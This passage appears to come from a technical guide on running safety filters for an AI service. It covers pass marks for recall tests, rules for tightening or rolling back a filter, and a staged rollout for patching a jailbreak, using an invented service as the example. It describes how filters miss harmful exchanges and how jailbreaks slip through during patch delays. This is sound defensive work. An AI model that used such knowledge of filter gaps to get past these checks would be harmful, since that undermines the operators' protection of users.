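A regular test with known harmful exchanges needs a different pass mark from a one-off test. If a filter's true recall stays at 95% and the team tests it on 100 fresh examples each week, it will catch fewer than 95 in about 38% of weeks and fewer than 90 in about 1%. If recall drops to 80%, the filter will almost certainly fail a test with a pass mark of 90. When the team reuses the same 100 examples, results vary almost not at all by chance, so any new miss is worth investigating.

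For the invented service, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tighten as fast as possible | Staff reproduce a jailbreak that gives attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere |
| Tighten after normal testing | The filter catches fewer than 90 of 100 fresh harmful examples, or the monthly estimate of misses doubles |
| Loosen | Other public models now give the same help, or the filter blocks one group far more than others, and red-teaming of the looser version finds no serious new hole |
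| Roll back | After an update, the flag rate exceeds 0.06% for a full day while the harmful share of flags falls, and verdicts on old exchanges have changed |

Sandoval and Topcu's five-point tolerance for wrongful blocks would be far too loose here, because it would allow 500,000 extra wrongful blocks a day on a service that normally has 5,000. A team guarding against rare harm should set this limit relative to its current rate of wrongful blocks, for example at 20% above it.

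Rolling back is harder when the new version also blocks a jailbreak, because the jailbreak would work again under the old version. Until the team has a better patch, it can send every request on the affected topic to a weaker model.

### Testing a rushed patch

Retraining a filter to stop one attack can easily make it too strict. Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama Guard 3 once, on 480 labeled exchanges, after repaired probes had failed to pass. The filter's recall rose by about 6 points, but the share of harmless exchanges it blocked also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%, and it exceeded the limit on wrongful blocks in four of five attempts. Combining the retrained filter with new probes fixed this. The retraining may not have been necessary, because the original filter with updated probes also passed a larger test.

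Anthropic's July retraining of Fable 5's filter had a similar cost for ordinary programmers. An urgent patch should therefore go through a shortened version of the usual stages:

- For an hour, staff test the patch offline on the reported jailbreak, on variations of it, and on old harmful and harmless exchanges.
- For another hour, the patched filter runs silently on all live traffic.
- For ten minutes, it blocks requests on 1% of servers, and then on all of them.

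The silent hour on the invented service covers about 417,000 exchanges and should produce about 210 flags. If the patch had raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%, there would be about 2,100 flags, and the team could stop the patch before it wrongly blocked an extra 45,000 exchanges a day. An hour is too short to reveal a problem in a less common language, so the team should keep running the longer checks after the patch takes effect.

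If attackers are using the jailbreak 10 times a day, the delay of 2 hours and 10 minutes lets through about one more harmful exchange. If it has spread widely and they are using it 1,000 times a day, the delay lets through about 90. In that case, the team should send all requests on the topic to a weaker model while testing the patch.
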